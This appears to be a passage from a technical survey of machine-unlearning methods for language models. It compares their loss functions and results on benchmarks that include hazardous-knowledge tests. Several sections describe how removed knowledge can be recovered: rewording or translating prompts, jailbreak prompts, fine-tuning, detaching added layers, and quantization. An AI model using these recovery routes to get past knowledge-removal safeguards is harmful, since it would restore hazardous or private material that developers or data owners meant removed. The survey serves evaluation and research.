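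| T5-3B, 10% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 60.8% | 22,140 | 10,460 |

The method preserved accuracy on new reviews and took between a fifth and a half of the time. Fine-tuning with reversed gradients on the forget set, the baseline closest to plain ascent, lowered test accuracy more, to 93.3% on T5-3B after removing 0.5% of the data. But the method's overshoot on the forget set grows as more data is removed. At 10%, T5-base's accuracy on those reviews is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while the retrained model still gets nine in ten right.

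The overshoot was smaller on summaries. After T5-base unlearned 0.5% of the conversations, it scored 37.2 ROUGE-L on them, compared with 42.0 for the retrained model and 62.7 for the original. Its test score of 38.5 was about the same as the retrained model's 38.1.

Chen and Yang also removed one loss at a time on the smallest IMDB task. Without the KL terms, forget-set accuracy was 90.8%, which they count as a failure to forget. Yet that is within two points of the retrained model's 92.5%. Without the ascent term, the loss on hidden words was 1.50, close to the retrained model's 1.52, while the full method raised it to 1.78. Measured against an oracle, then, each repelling term is responsible for an overshoot. (Dropping the KL terms did lower test accuracy from 93.0% to 91.4%, so they do something useful as well.)

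In one experiment, unlearning layers gave higher test accuracy than retraining. Chen and Yang gave 10% of the training reviews wrong labels, then had the model unlearn those reviews. Test accuracy was 91.8% before unlearning, 92.5% after retraining without the mislabelled reviews and 93.0% with unlearning layers. This is probably because the task has only two labels, so pushing the model away from the wrong one pushes it towards the right one. Unlearning would in effect have given the model correct labels for 10% of the data, which the retrained model never had. That is useful for correcting labelling errors, but it isn't evidence that unlearning layers remove data more thoroughly.

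The privacy test is also hard to interpret. A classifier that used the model's internal representations to distinguish forget-set examples from retained ones scored 54% before unlearning and 57% after. Because this attack barely worked on the original model, the test can't show that unlearning protects anyone.

### Merging layers from successive requests

Deletion requests arrive over time, and the damage from handling each one can accumulate. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) describes the combined loss of utility as catastrophic. Chen and Yang address this by training a separate layer for each request and then merging the layers into one.

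Let Xᵢ hold the representations of the i-th forget set just before the added layer, and let Wᵢ be the weights of the layer trained to forget it. The merged layer W should produce nearly the same output as Wᵢ on that set, for every i. This is a linear regression, so it has an exact solution that needs no further training:

W = (Σᵢ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ Σᵢ XᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ

The result is a weighted average in which each layer counts most in the directions its own forget set uses. In one sequence of three requests on T5-base, each to forget 1% of the data, continuing to train a single layer lowered test accuracy from 93.0% after the first request to 91.0% after the third. With merged layers, it fell only to 92.4%. Retraining gave 91.3%.

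Merging requires the matrices XᵢᵀXᵢ but not the deleted text, which Chen and Yang present as a privacy benefit. The benefit is only partial, because the matrix for a single token's representation determines that representation up to its sign. For small requests, the stored matrix may therefore still hold much of what the person asked to delete.

### The objectives beside LLMU's

The table sets the parts of the three objectives next to each other.

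| Part | LLMU | SCRUB | Chen and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push on the forget set | Raise the loss on the unwanted answer | Raise the KL divergence from the original model | Raise the KL divergence from the original model and the loss on hidden words |
| Replacement answer | Random text from the normal data | None | None |
| Distillation on retained data | KL divergence from the original model | The same | The same |
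| Training on correct retained answers | None | Cross-entropy | Task loss |
| Order of updates | All losses at every step | Alternating passes | Alternating passes |

LLMU's retention loss and SCRUB's α term are the same formula, except that LLMU applies it to every token of an answer and SCRUB applies it once per image. LLMU therefore uses distillation as well as gradient ascent. Chen and Yang's method also combines the two, as does the baseline that Maini and colleagues call "KL Minimization", which is LLMU without the random answers.

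Even on the forget set, SCRUB is close to gradient ascent. KL divergence from a fixed teacher equals cross-entropy minus a constant, so maximising it is gradient ascent with the teacher's full set of probabilities as the target instead of the one correct token. If the teacher gives the memorised token nearly all the probability, the two gradients are nearly identical.

They differ when the teacher is less certain. In the four-token example, the teacher gives Elm a probability of 0.83. Maximising KL divergence reverses the ordinary distillation push, so a step of size 1 changes Elm's logit by the student's probability minus the teacher's. This has some odd consequences:

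- At the start, student and teacher agree, so the push is exactly zero. Something else has to separate them. In SCRUB, weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights at every step) is enough, and in Chen and Yang's method the opening pass over the retain set does it.
- Once the student's probability for Elm has fallen to 0.25, each step lowers the logit by 0.58. As the probability approaches zero, the drop approaches 0.83 per step and stays there.
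- If the student instead drifts up to 0.90, the next step raises Elm's logit by 0.07. The student then becomes more certain of the memorised address, and the divergence still grows without limit because the other three tokens are losing their probability.

The last case follows from the formula, and neither paper reports it. It is probably rare when the teacher is almost certain of the memorised answer, because the student then has little room to give that answer a higher probability. But it means a student can disagree with its teacher without forgetting. Gradient ascent on the token itself, by contrast, always lowers the probability of "Elm".

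Like raising a loss, maximising KL divergence has no natural end. *Unlearning That Lasts* points out that KL divergence has no upper bound, even though its gradients do. Bounded gradients limit the size of each step, but they don't stop the steps from adding up. *Negative Preference Optimization* measured this divergence on the forget set for several unlearning methods and found that they performed best when it was moderate. The paper concludes that maximising it may be the wrong objective. SCRUB's retain passes and rewinding in effect stop the divergence at a moderate value, which the objective itself does not specify. *f-SCRUB* instead changes the objective, replacing KL divergence with other f-divergences, some of which have an upper limit.

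Changing the teacher is another way to get a stopping point. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes an "incompetent teacher", a smaller model that may not have memorised the text. To unlearn something from Llama 2 7B, for example, a developer could train it on the forget set to match TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. A version of this idea did badly when Kurmanji and colleagues tested it on images. When they removed a CIFAR-100 class, forget error reached only 64% after one pass, against 100% for SCRUB, and test error rose to 44%. They wrote their own implementation because no code was available, so the comparison may not be entirely fair.

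### When the added layers come off

Chen and Yang say their ascent term is meant to ensure that nobody can easily extract the deleted information from the original model. But they never change the original model's weights, so the protection applies only while the unlearning layers are attached. Anyone who has the files can remove those layers and recover the original model without any relearning.

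Later papers treat this as an advantage. *BLADE* (2026) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two small matrices to each frozen weight matrix, and lists easier rollback and debugging among the benefits of being able to switch the change off. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, adapters in the same position as Chen and Yang's initially change nothing, and removing them restores the original computation. Removable layers are convenient for a company that serves a model over the internet and wants to suppress some outputs, since users can't access the layers. They are hard to reconcile with a request to delete data, because the company still has a model trained on that data. They also offer almost no protection against misuse of a model with downloadable weights.

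A developer can merge the unlearning layers into the base weights so that no separate part remains to remove. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by adding the trained LoRA matrices to the base weights. A purely linear layer like the one in Chen and Yang's merging formula could also be multiplied into the matrix before it. Merging doesn't change what the model computes, so any knowledge that survived under the layers is still there. *Forgetting Only What Matters* warns that rounding the weights to fewer bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, can erase small, scattered updates and bring back some of the forgotten material.

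Small layers don't solve the problem of the unbounded objective either. *BLADE* argues that LoRA's limited capacity keeps the weights from drifting badly even under aggressive forgetting. *Stable Forgetting* goes further and passes the adapter's weights through a bounded function. This seems justified, because a low-rank update limits the directions in which the weights can move but not how far.

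Where an unlearning method stores its changes is a separate choice from which loss it uses. *LUNE* (2025), for instance, includes a baseline that applies LLMU, the method of Yao and colleagues, through LoRA adapters on a frozen model. An LLMU model built that way is as easy to reverse as Chen and Yang's, because the adapters can be detached. SCRUB updates the network's own weights, so it has no added component to remove.

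## Independent tests of LLMU, with SCRUB as the distillation comparison

Li and colleagues tested both LLMU and SCRUB on a broad measure of knowledge in the paper that introduced WMDP. Yao and colleagues never ran such a test on LLMU.

### Hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B

Li and colleagues tested four methods on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model: LLMU, SCRUB, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), and their own method, which they first called CUT and later RMU. SSD shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

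LLMU was designed to unlearn from prompts with unwanted answers, but the forget set here held biology papers and GitHub passages about hacking. The retain set was Wikipedia text, and the methods had no access to the WMDP questions. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, so the chemistry questions show how precise each method is.

The table gives the results from the latest version of the paper. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates a model's conversational answers from 1 to 10.

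| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | WMDP chemistry | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, untouched | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 41.4% | 44.7% | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 51.2% | 1.43 |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 40.7% | 5.48 |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 7.10 |

LLMU lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on biology, 4.5 on cybersecurity and 4.4 on chemistry, which was not an unlearning target. MMLU accuracy fell by 13.4 points, about three times as much, so these results give no sign that LLMU affected the hazardous material selectively.

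The MMLU result is worse than it looks, because guessing already earns 25%. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, so 58.1% means it knows about 44% of the answers and 44.7% means it knows about 26%. By this estimate LLMU destroyed two-fifths of the general knowledge that MMLU measures and only a ninth of the hazardous biology. (The estimate is crude, since a model can rule out some options without knowing the answer.)

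The model scored 1.00 on MT-Bench, the lowest possible, which means the judge gave every answer the minimum rating. It still got 44.7% on MMLU, where it only has to rank the tokens A, B, C and D. Anyone who looked only at MMLU would have thought the model was weakened and missed that it could no longer hold a conversation.

SCRUB did better than LLMU on biology and matched it on cybersecurity. By the same estimate, it removed about half of the hazardous biology knowledge and a fifth of the general knowledge. But SCRUB's MT-Bench score of 1.43 means that it had collapsed too, leaving both models unusable. The first version of the paper shows the same pattern for SCRUB. Compared with the untouched model, its score fell from 65.5% to 45.2% on biology, from 42.9% to 38.4% on cybersecurity, and from 58.5% to 53.7% on MMLU.

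RMU avoided the collapse. It changes the model's activations, the internal numbers that one layer passes to the next, instead of its output probabilities. On forget-set text it minimises

L_forget = average over tokens of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

where M(t) is the activation at one layer, u is a fixed random direction and c sets the length of the target. On the retain set it minimises the squared distance from the original model's activations. Both distances have a minimum of zero, so training has somewhere to stop, which ascent lacks. RMU was not perfectly precise, though. Accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is chance level.

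### How fair the comparison was

Li and colleagues had to adapt LLMU to plain text, and some of their choices may have hurt its performance. They cut each example to 200 characters and trained on two at a time for at most 1,000 steps. They were therefore trying to remove whole fields of knowledge using at most 400,000 characters of forget text, about the length of one novel.

They also trained LoRA adapters rather than all the weights, with learning rates between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻³. ByteDance's script for LLMU uses 2 × 10⁻⁶. LoRA usually needs higher rates than full training, but the top of that range is 2,500 times ByteDance's rate.

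Li and colleagues, however, tested 36 LLMU configurations, combining four learning rates, three training lengths and three weights on the forget loss. They report that, across the search, the rival methods either failed to lower WMDP scores or badly reduced MMLU scores. They explain SCRUB's result by saying that it is known to do poorly when most of the relevant training data is missing from the forget set. They did not test the rival methods on larger models.

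My reading of this would be easier if another group had repeated it, and at first sight one did.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, report WMDP and MMLU scores for LLMU, SCRUB and SSD. Their scores for the untouched model differ slightly from Li and colleagues', but their scores for these three methods match to the decimal, so they probably copied those rows.

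### LLMU under changed prompts

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* compared LLMU with RMU on Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. It used the WMDP forget sets and a messier set of Wikipedia articles from biology categories. For each combination, the researchers did about ten training runs and looked for a saved model that scored under 20% on the forgotten subject, over 50% on MMLU and over 5 on MT-Bench.

They then changed the prompts by putting five solved questions from another subject before the real question, rephrasing it, or translating it. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten subject, with the most successful change for each model.

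| Model and forget set | Original | LLMU | LLMU, changed prompt | RMU | RMU, changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, Wikipedia biology | 64.6% | 7.4% | 25.9% | 9.7% | 29.8% |
| Zephyr, WMDP biology | 66.3% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Zephyr, WMDP cyber | 42.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 10.6% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3, Wikipedia biology | 69.6% | 11.7% | 39.6% | 13.6% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3, WMDP biology | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 10.8% | 21.3% |
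| Llama 3, WMDP cyber | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8% | 6.0% | 16.4% |

A score of 3% on four-option questions is far below chance because a missing answer counts as wrong. After LLMU, Llama 3 was right on 59.4% of the WMDP biology questions it answered, so it must have answered only about 5% of the full set. Translating the questions into Hindi raised the share answered to about 77%, and 48.6% of those answers were correct. LLMU had mostly stopped the model from answering, but much of the knowledge remained. After RMU, only 29.6% of Llama 3's answers were correct, which is close to chance.

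The paper's headline figure, an increase in accuracy of up to 1,750%, comes from LLMU on cybersecurity, where accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%. That is still below chance and well below the original 46.6%. The rise to 37.4% on biology is better evidence that knowledge survived, as is the finding that fine-tuning on unrelated web text restored nearly all the lost accuracy for both methods.

LLMU also did more damage than RMU on the WMDP task. It lowered Llama 3's MMLU score from 65.1% to 51.2% and its MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 5.17. Both reduced scores are just above the minimums the researchers had set, so the selection rule partly determined them. On the Wikipedia task, the two methods did similar damage.

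Perplexity shows a much larger gap. It is e raised to the average cross-entropy, so a perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. On ordinary web text, Zephyr's perplexity was 7.9 before unlearning, 10.3 after RMU on the Wikipedia set, and 2.13 billion after LLMU. Guessing uniformly from Zephyr's 32,000-token vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000. A few tokens with an enormous loss can dominate the average cross-entropy, which may explain how the LLMU model still passed the MT-Bench minimum.

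The main caveat is that this version of LLMU had no random mismatch loss, which is meant to keep the model's text coherent. The researchers acknowledge that including it might have improved the results. Their limitations section lists the forget loss as the missing one, apparently by mistake, since nothing else in LLMU would have driven the forgetting. They also saved LLMU models only every 500 steps, compared with every 50 for RMU, and quality varied a lot from one saved model to the next, so they may have missed a better LLMU model between saves.

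### LLMU as a baseline in later papers

LLMU looks better at removing specific texts. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-7B on BBC news articles or a Harry Potter novel, then tried to reverse the effect. Their oracle was the model before fine-tuning. The "gap" in the table is the average difference from the oracle on four measures of similarity to the original text, so lower is better.

| Method | Gap, news | Utility, news | Distinct tokens, news | Gap, novel | Utility, novel | Distinct tokens, novel |
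|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 71.2 | 53.3 | 61% | 74.7 | 52.6 | 63.4% |
| Oracle | 0 | 59.2 | 28% | 0 | 59.2 | 18% |
| Plain ascent | 12.4 | 33.1 | 0.8% | 23.4 | 32.2 | 3.4% |
| Ascent with KL penalty | 6.5 | 48.9 | 28.4% | 1.0 | 47.4 | 22.8% |
| Random mismatch | 3.9 | 53.5 | 65.7% | 8.2 | 50.4 | 40.3% |
| LLMU | 18.4 | 49.1 | 38% | 2.3 | 46.7 | 20% |
| SCRUB | 12.7 | 33.9 | 2.3% | 7.1 | 32.0 | 2.2% |

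Here LLMU kept most of its utility and SCRUB collapsed, which reverses their order on WMDP. LLMU's extra losses clearly prevented the damage that plain ascent caused. But ascent with a KL penalty, which is LLMU without the random answers, came closer to the oracle on both texts at nearly the same utility. Random answers without ascent kept more utility than LLMU on both texts. At least with these settings, combining ascent and random answers did not preserve the advantages of each. Both this paper and LLMU's list an author named Yang Liu, so the test may not be fully independent.

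*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* ran LLMU on TOFU's smallest task.

| Base model | Forget quality, ascent | Forget quality, LLMU | Utility, original | Utility, ascent | Utility, LLMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0068 | 0.0030 | 0.624 | 0.599 | 0.600 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0541 | 0.0068 | 0.511 | 0.485 | 0.185 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.0541 | 0.0143 | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.511 |

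LLMU never reached a forget quality of 0.05, and plain ascent beat it on all three models. These differences are smaller than they seem, because with 40 questions the largest gap between two distributions can only be a multiple of 1/40, so p-values move in steps. On Llama 2, the p-values 0.0068 and 0.0030 correspond to gaps of 15/40 and 16/40, which differ by a single question. The loss of utility on OPT-2.7B is much harder to dismiss. LLMU's ROUGE-L score on the forgotten authors was 0.02 on that model, against 0.42 for the oracle, so it had suppressed far more than it should have.

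The paper's Harry Potter results for LLMU come from an earlier paper. The Llama 2 results are LLMU's best in the independent tests covered here. The model's distance from the oracle fell from 3.66 to 0.20, while perplexity rose only from 8.95 to 9.05 and average accuracy on nine general tests fell from 56.2% to 55.0%. On OPT-2.7B, however, LLMU made the model less like the oracle, increasing the distance from 1.53 to 2.46.

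These uneven results suggest that tuning matters as much as the choice of method. Wang and colleagues try to separate their effects by averaging the weights of the original and unlearned models, using just enough of the original to restore performance on retained data, and then comparing how much forgetting remains. They find that, by this measure, well-tuned variants of gradient ascent can rival or beat many newer methods, whose apparent success sometimes comes from forgetting too much or too little.

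### Repairs to the forget loss

LLMU leaves the ascent term alone and adds other losses around it. Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the term itself. For an unwanted answer with probability p under the current model and p₀ under the original, its loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β controls how sharply the method slows down. The gradient is that of ascent multiplied by

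W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start, p equals p₀, so W is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, W shrinks towards zero. NPO's loss also has a lower bound of zero, unlike ascent's.

SimNPO, a later variant by Fan and colleagues, removes the original model from the formula, so it needs no frozen copy in memory. It also adjusts for the answer's length |y|. In its simplest form, the loss is (2/β) log(1 + p^(β/|y|)). Unlearning slows according to how likely the answer is now, rather than how far its probability has fallen.

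The table shows the push on Elm's logit in the four-token example, with β set to 1.

| Probability of Elm | Ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

With steps of size 1, NPO would take about 1,000 steps to bring Elm down to 0.0002, while ascent passes that level within ten. *Negative Preference Optimization* proves a similar result for a simple classifier, where the distance from the starting weights grows with the logarithm of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it. NPO's slower pace greatly delays collapse, but neither method stops at 0.25, the level of an uninformed model, though both push less hard there.

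For each forget example, label smoothing adds several harmless ones on similar subjects, either taken from the retain set or written by GPT-4o-mini. A smoothing rate r sets the weights, and a negative weight means gradient ascent. With three harmless examples and r = −0.4, the forget example gets a weight of −1.3 and each harmless one gets +0.1. The method thus resembles LLMU's random mismatch, but uses relevant text instead of random text. A positive r gives the harmless examples negative weights, so the model unlearns them slightly too.

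The paper derives the best r by minimizing the length of each update. Short updates limit drift but do not guarantee forgetting, and in any case the researchers fix r before training. The ascent term is still unbounded, and a negative r makes it stronger.

On the Harry Potter task, plain ascent raised OPT-2.7B's perplexity from 16 to about 10⁷¹. With label smoothing, the lowest perplexity was still about 670,000. One smoothed model with a perplexity above 10⁷² got a perfect forgetting score, because that score measures only how much the model's output resembles the novel. On MUSE's news task, label smoothing left a retained-knowledge score of 1.9, against 55.2 for the original model. The paper counts 1.9 as a pass because it is above zero.

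The choice of harmless text may matter more than r. On Llama 2, no value of r raised TOFU forget quality above 0.0068 when the harmless text came from the retain set. With text from GPT-4o-mini, forget quality reached 0.27 and utility stayed at 0.62. On Phi-1.5, the same change made forget quality worse.

### Plain ascent in 2026

*BLADE* gives recent results for plain gradient ascent and three methods meant to fix its problems, averaged over five runs. The TOFU columns are for Llama 3.2 1B, and the MUSE columns are for Llama 2 7B on the Harry Potter books.

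| Method | TOFU utility, 1% removed | TOFU utility, 5% | TOFU utility, 10% | Probability of forgotten answers, 10% | MUSE retained knowledge | MUSE verbatim recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.597 | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.687 | 0.145 |
| Plain ascent | 0.596 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ascent with retain training | 0.581 | 0.453 | 0.435 | 0.047 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
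| NPO | 0.596 | 0.454 | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.574 | 0.342 |
| SimNPO | 0.594 | 0.596 | 0.597 | 0.842 | 0.600 | 0.002 |

Plain gradient ascent doesn't harm the model on the smallest task, but it also forgets little there. On every larger task, it ruins the model. Adding ordinary training on the retain set prevents this on TOFU but not on the books. NPO leaves the model usable on both, though with a real loss of utility on TOFU. SimNPO keeps its utility on TOFU by forgetting almost nothing, yet it does well on the books. This difference is probably due more to its settings than to its loss function.

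None of these rows reports results for LLMU. *BLADE* cites Yao and colleagues for the version with retain training, but that version lacks LLMU's random answers and KL penalty. It does share LLMU's unbounded forget loss, so its failure on the books suggests that LLMU could fail there too.

*BLADE* also tested whether stronger protection could make ascent safe. Its forget loss raises the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the vocabulary, and stops applying to a token once the entropy there reaches a set level. A separate constraint tightens whenever performance on the retain set drops. Replacing the forget loss with ascent, while keeping the constraint and the LoRA adapters, cut retained knowledge on the books from 0.658 to 0.060. With NPO instead, the model kept its knowledge but also kept almost all of its verbatim recall of the books.

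## Who's Harry Potter: fine-tuning on generic replacement predictions

LLMU's random mismatch loss trains the model to respond to forget prompts with unrelated text. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) instead used replacements that fit the prompt. For each token of the text they wanted to remove, they estimated what a model that had never been trained on that text would have predicted, then trained the original model on those estimates. They tested the method, which later papers call WHP, on the Harry Potter novels.

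"Who's Harry Potter" reports that gradient ascent did not give promising results. If a character in the novel says "Hello. My name is" and the next token is "Harry", ascent on that token mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is", because most tokens in a novel depend on ordinary language and not on the plot. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", ascent on "Ron" would mostly make "Hermione" more likely, as with "Gun" and "Poison" in LLMU.

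### Building the labels

Eldan and Russinovich first fine-tune a copy of the original model further on the books. This "reinforced" model completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when the prompt has no other link to the novels. Tokens whose logits rise during the extra training probably depend on the books, so the method lowers them:

v_generic = v_original − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_original)

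Each v is a list of logits, one per token, and α sets the strength (5 in the paper). The maximum keeps the formula from raising the logits of tokens whose logits fell in the reinforced model. The table applies the formula to the four-token address example, using invented logits for the reinforced model.

| Token | Original logit | Reinforced logit | Rise | Generic logit | Generic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
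| Elm | 5 | 7 | 2 | −5 | 0.0003 |
| Oak | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Mill | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Park | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |

Oak now has the highest logit, so it becomes the label. But if the original model already predicts Elm so strongly that extra training doesn't raise its logit, Elm keeps the highest logit and the method trains the model to give the address it should forget. The formula can also fail when the extra training only reorders two names from the books. If the logit for "Hermione" rises and the logit for "Ron" does not, "Ron" becomes the label.

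Eldan and Russinovich therefore also remove the clues from the text. They had GPT-4 list names and expressions peculiar to the books and suggest a generic substitute for each, producing a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". After "Harry Potter studies", the original model favours "magic" as the next word. With an unknown name in his place, it should favour something like "art". Training then teaches the model to make that same prediction after the real name, which should break the link between Harry Potter and magic.

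The full procedure is:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set to get the reinforced model.
2. Split the text into blocks of 512 tokens. Run the original model on each block with generic names, and the reinforced model on the block as written.
3. Wherever the reinforced model's logit is higher, subtract α times the difference from the original model's logit.
4. Take the token with the highest resulting logit as the label.
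5. Fine-tune the original model to predict these labels from the unaltered text.

Combining the two techniques helps when the original model already predicts the answer with high confidence. Suppose that model gives Elm a logit of 1 when the text is about a stranger, while the reinforced model gives it 5 when the text names the real person. The difference is 4, so Elm's logit drops to −19.

Swapping names also causes inconsistencies. In "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the label for the second "Harry" would be "Jon". To limit this, Eldan and Russinovich leave repeated names out of the loss and lower the logits of substitutes for names that have already appeared in the block.

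### How far this is distillation

*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) describes the method in terms of a teacher and a student. If the fact to unlearn is Wilhelm Wattenbach's birth year, the original model's predictions after "Paul Marston was born in" become the teacher's distribution. The student learns to make the same predictions when the text names Wattenbach instead. This is close to self-distillation, although the reinforced model also affects the targets.

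Unlike ordinary distillation, the method uses hard labels, which keep only the teacher's top token. In the table above, ordinary distillation would stop raising the probability of "Oak" once the student reached 0.79. With "Oak" as the only correct answer, training keeps raising its probability until it reaches 1. This may be partly why the model's predictions after "Harry Potter studies" became narrower. Over 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" fell from 0.22 to zero, while that of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

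Even so, this loss has a minimum of zero, unlike LLMU's forget loss. As with LLMU's random mismatch loss, the gradient that lowers Elm's probability shrinks as that probability approaches zero.

WHP also has no retain set. Many of the labels are ordinary words the model would have predicted anyway, and training on these probably helps preserve its general ability.

### The original experiment

Eldan and Russinovich applied the method to the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Their forget set combined the novels (2.1 million tokens) with synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-style entries about them (1 million tokens). They report about one GPU hour of fine-tuning in the abstract, but roughly 30 minutes on four GPUs, or two GPU hours, in the introduction. Both figures are tiny compared with the 184,000 GPU hours of Llama 2's original training, though they seem to leave out training the reinforced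 model and the calls to GPT-4.

"Who's Harry Potter" measured forgetting with two "familiarity" scores. For the first, GPT-4 graded the model's completions of 300 prompts, giving full marks for details unique to the books and a fifth of that for typical wizard themes the prompt had not hinted at. The second is the average probability the model gives to book-specific next tokens on 30 prompts. The table also includes a version that uses generic names without the reinforced model and is tuned to match the full method's familiarity. The seven benchmark scores are percentages.

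| Measure | Original | 20 steps | 120 steps | Generic names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, completions | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 | Matched |
| Familiarity, probabilities | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.006 | Not reported |
| ARC-challenge | 44.0 | 43.1 | 41.4 | 40 |
| ARC-easy | 74.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 70 |
| BoolQ | 80.7 | 80.2 | 79.6 | 79 |
| HellaSwag | 57.7 | 56.9 | 55.7 | 54 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.8 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 33 |
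| PIQA | 76.7 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 75 |
| WinoGrande | 66.3 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 61 |

The first 20 fine-tuning steps removed 86% of the completion familiarity without lowering the average benchmark score. By step 120, the average had fallen by 1.4 percentage points. Using generic names alone lowered the average by 3.1 points for the same amount of forgetting. Using the reinforced model alone barely worked and failed completely on simple prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends.

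The benchmarks only test how the model chooses between answers, but the samples printed in the paper are also fluent. When the prompt mentioned Harry's best friends in class, the unlearned model named them Sarah and Emily and continued the scene.

The fine-tuned model still leaked some knowledge of the books. When asked for famous fictional schools, it listed Hogwarts and placed it in a series called "Harry Hex". It also produced "Mudblood", the books' insult for people with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich describe these leaks as Wikipedia-level knowledge and suspect they come from training text the forget set did not cover.

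Eldan and Russinovich also doubt that the method would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names to replace and often conveys abstract ideas. GPT-4's knowledge of the novels may also have helped the method work on them. Because their tests could miss knowledge that a determined attacker would find, they released the model and invited others to probe it.

### An independent audit

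Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the released model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. On their version of the completion test, the model's familiarity score was 0.09, 77% below Llama 2's. The original paper had reported a 98% drop. Lynch, Guo and colleagues then ran eight further tests.

| Test | What the researchers did | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
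| Other languages | Translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian | Still less familiar than Llama 2, though both scored poorly |
| Jailbreaks | Used two prompts designed to draw out hidden knowledge | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Context | Added the opening lines of the first book, or a summary of the series | Familiarity rose |
| Fine-tuning | Trained on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three books | After 8,000, familiarity came close to that of the untouched Llama 2 |
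| Trivia | Asked questions from a set of 1,239 | Better than Llama 2 on short answers, slightly worse on two-option questions |
| Internal readout | Trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to find the right answer | As accurate as with Llama 2 on easy questions, slightly worse on hard ones |
| Prompting | Told Llama 2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter | Llama 2 remained more familiar than the unlearned model |
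| Side effects | Measured familiarity with five related subjects | Lower than Llama 2 in four of them |

The trivia results are the most damaging. WHP trains the model not to produce words from the books, and the familiarity score mostly counts such words. A two-option question needs only "A" or "B" as an answer, and there most of the difference between the models disappeared. The method seems to have changed what the model writes about Harry Potter much more than what it can recognise. (It is odd that unlearning improved the short answers, so small differences on that test probably mean little.)

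The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence that the knowledge remained after unlearning, because the 8,000 sentences are about a tenth of the series and would teach any model some of the names. When Lynch and colleagues gave Llama 2 the same training, it still did better than the unlearned model. They had no comparison model trained without the books, so it is unclear how much of the recovery was new learning.

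The side effects included less familiarity with English mythology and with the making of the Harry Potter films. A model trained without the novels could still have learned about both from other sources, so the unlearning went further than it should have. Eldan and Russinovich had expected their method to remove some related material and suggested restoring it with further fine-tuning.

*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes another attack, in which Shi and colleagues could still identify passages of the novels as training data after unlearning. The survey suggests that resisting such an attacker may be too high a standard for a large body of text, and that performance on average prompts may be a better measure. But the model could still answer the trivia questions, which are ordinary prompts.

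### The version in MUSE

MUSE also reports results for WHP, but Lee and colleagues tested a much simpler procedure. They compute each token's probability while the model is writing:

p = p_original − α(p_reinforced − p_original)

This version uses no generic names and no final fine-tuning. It resembles the reinforced-model half of the method, which barely worked on its own in Eldan and Russinovich's experiment. Lee and colleagues set α to 4 for news and 256 for the Harry Potter books. When α is 256, the formula gives a negative number for any token whose probability rises by more than about 0.4% of its original value, which presumably rules that token out.

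| Model | Verbatim recall, news | Factual recall, news | Utility, news | Verbatim recall, books | Factual recall, books | Utility, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Oracle | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Simplified WHP | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
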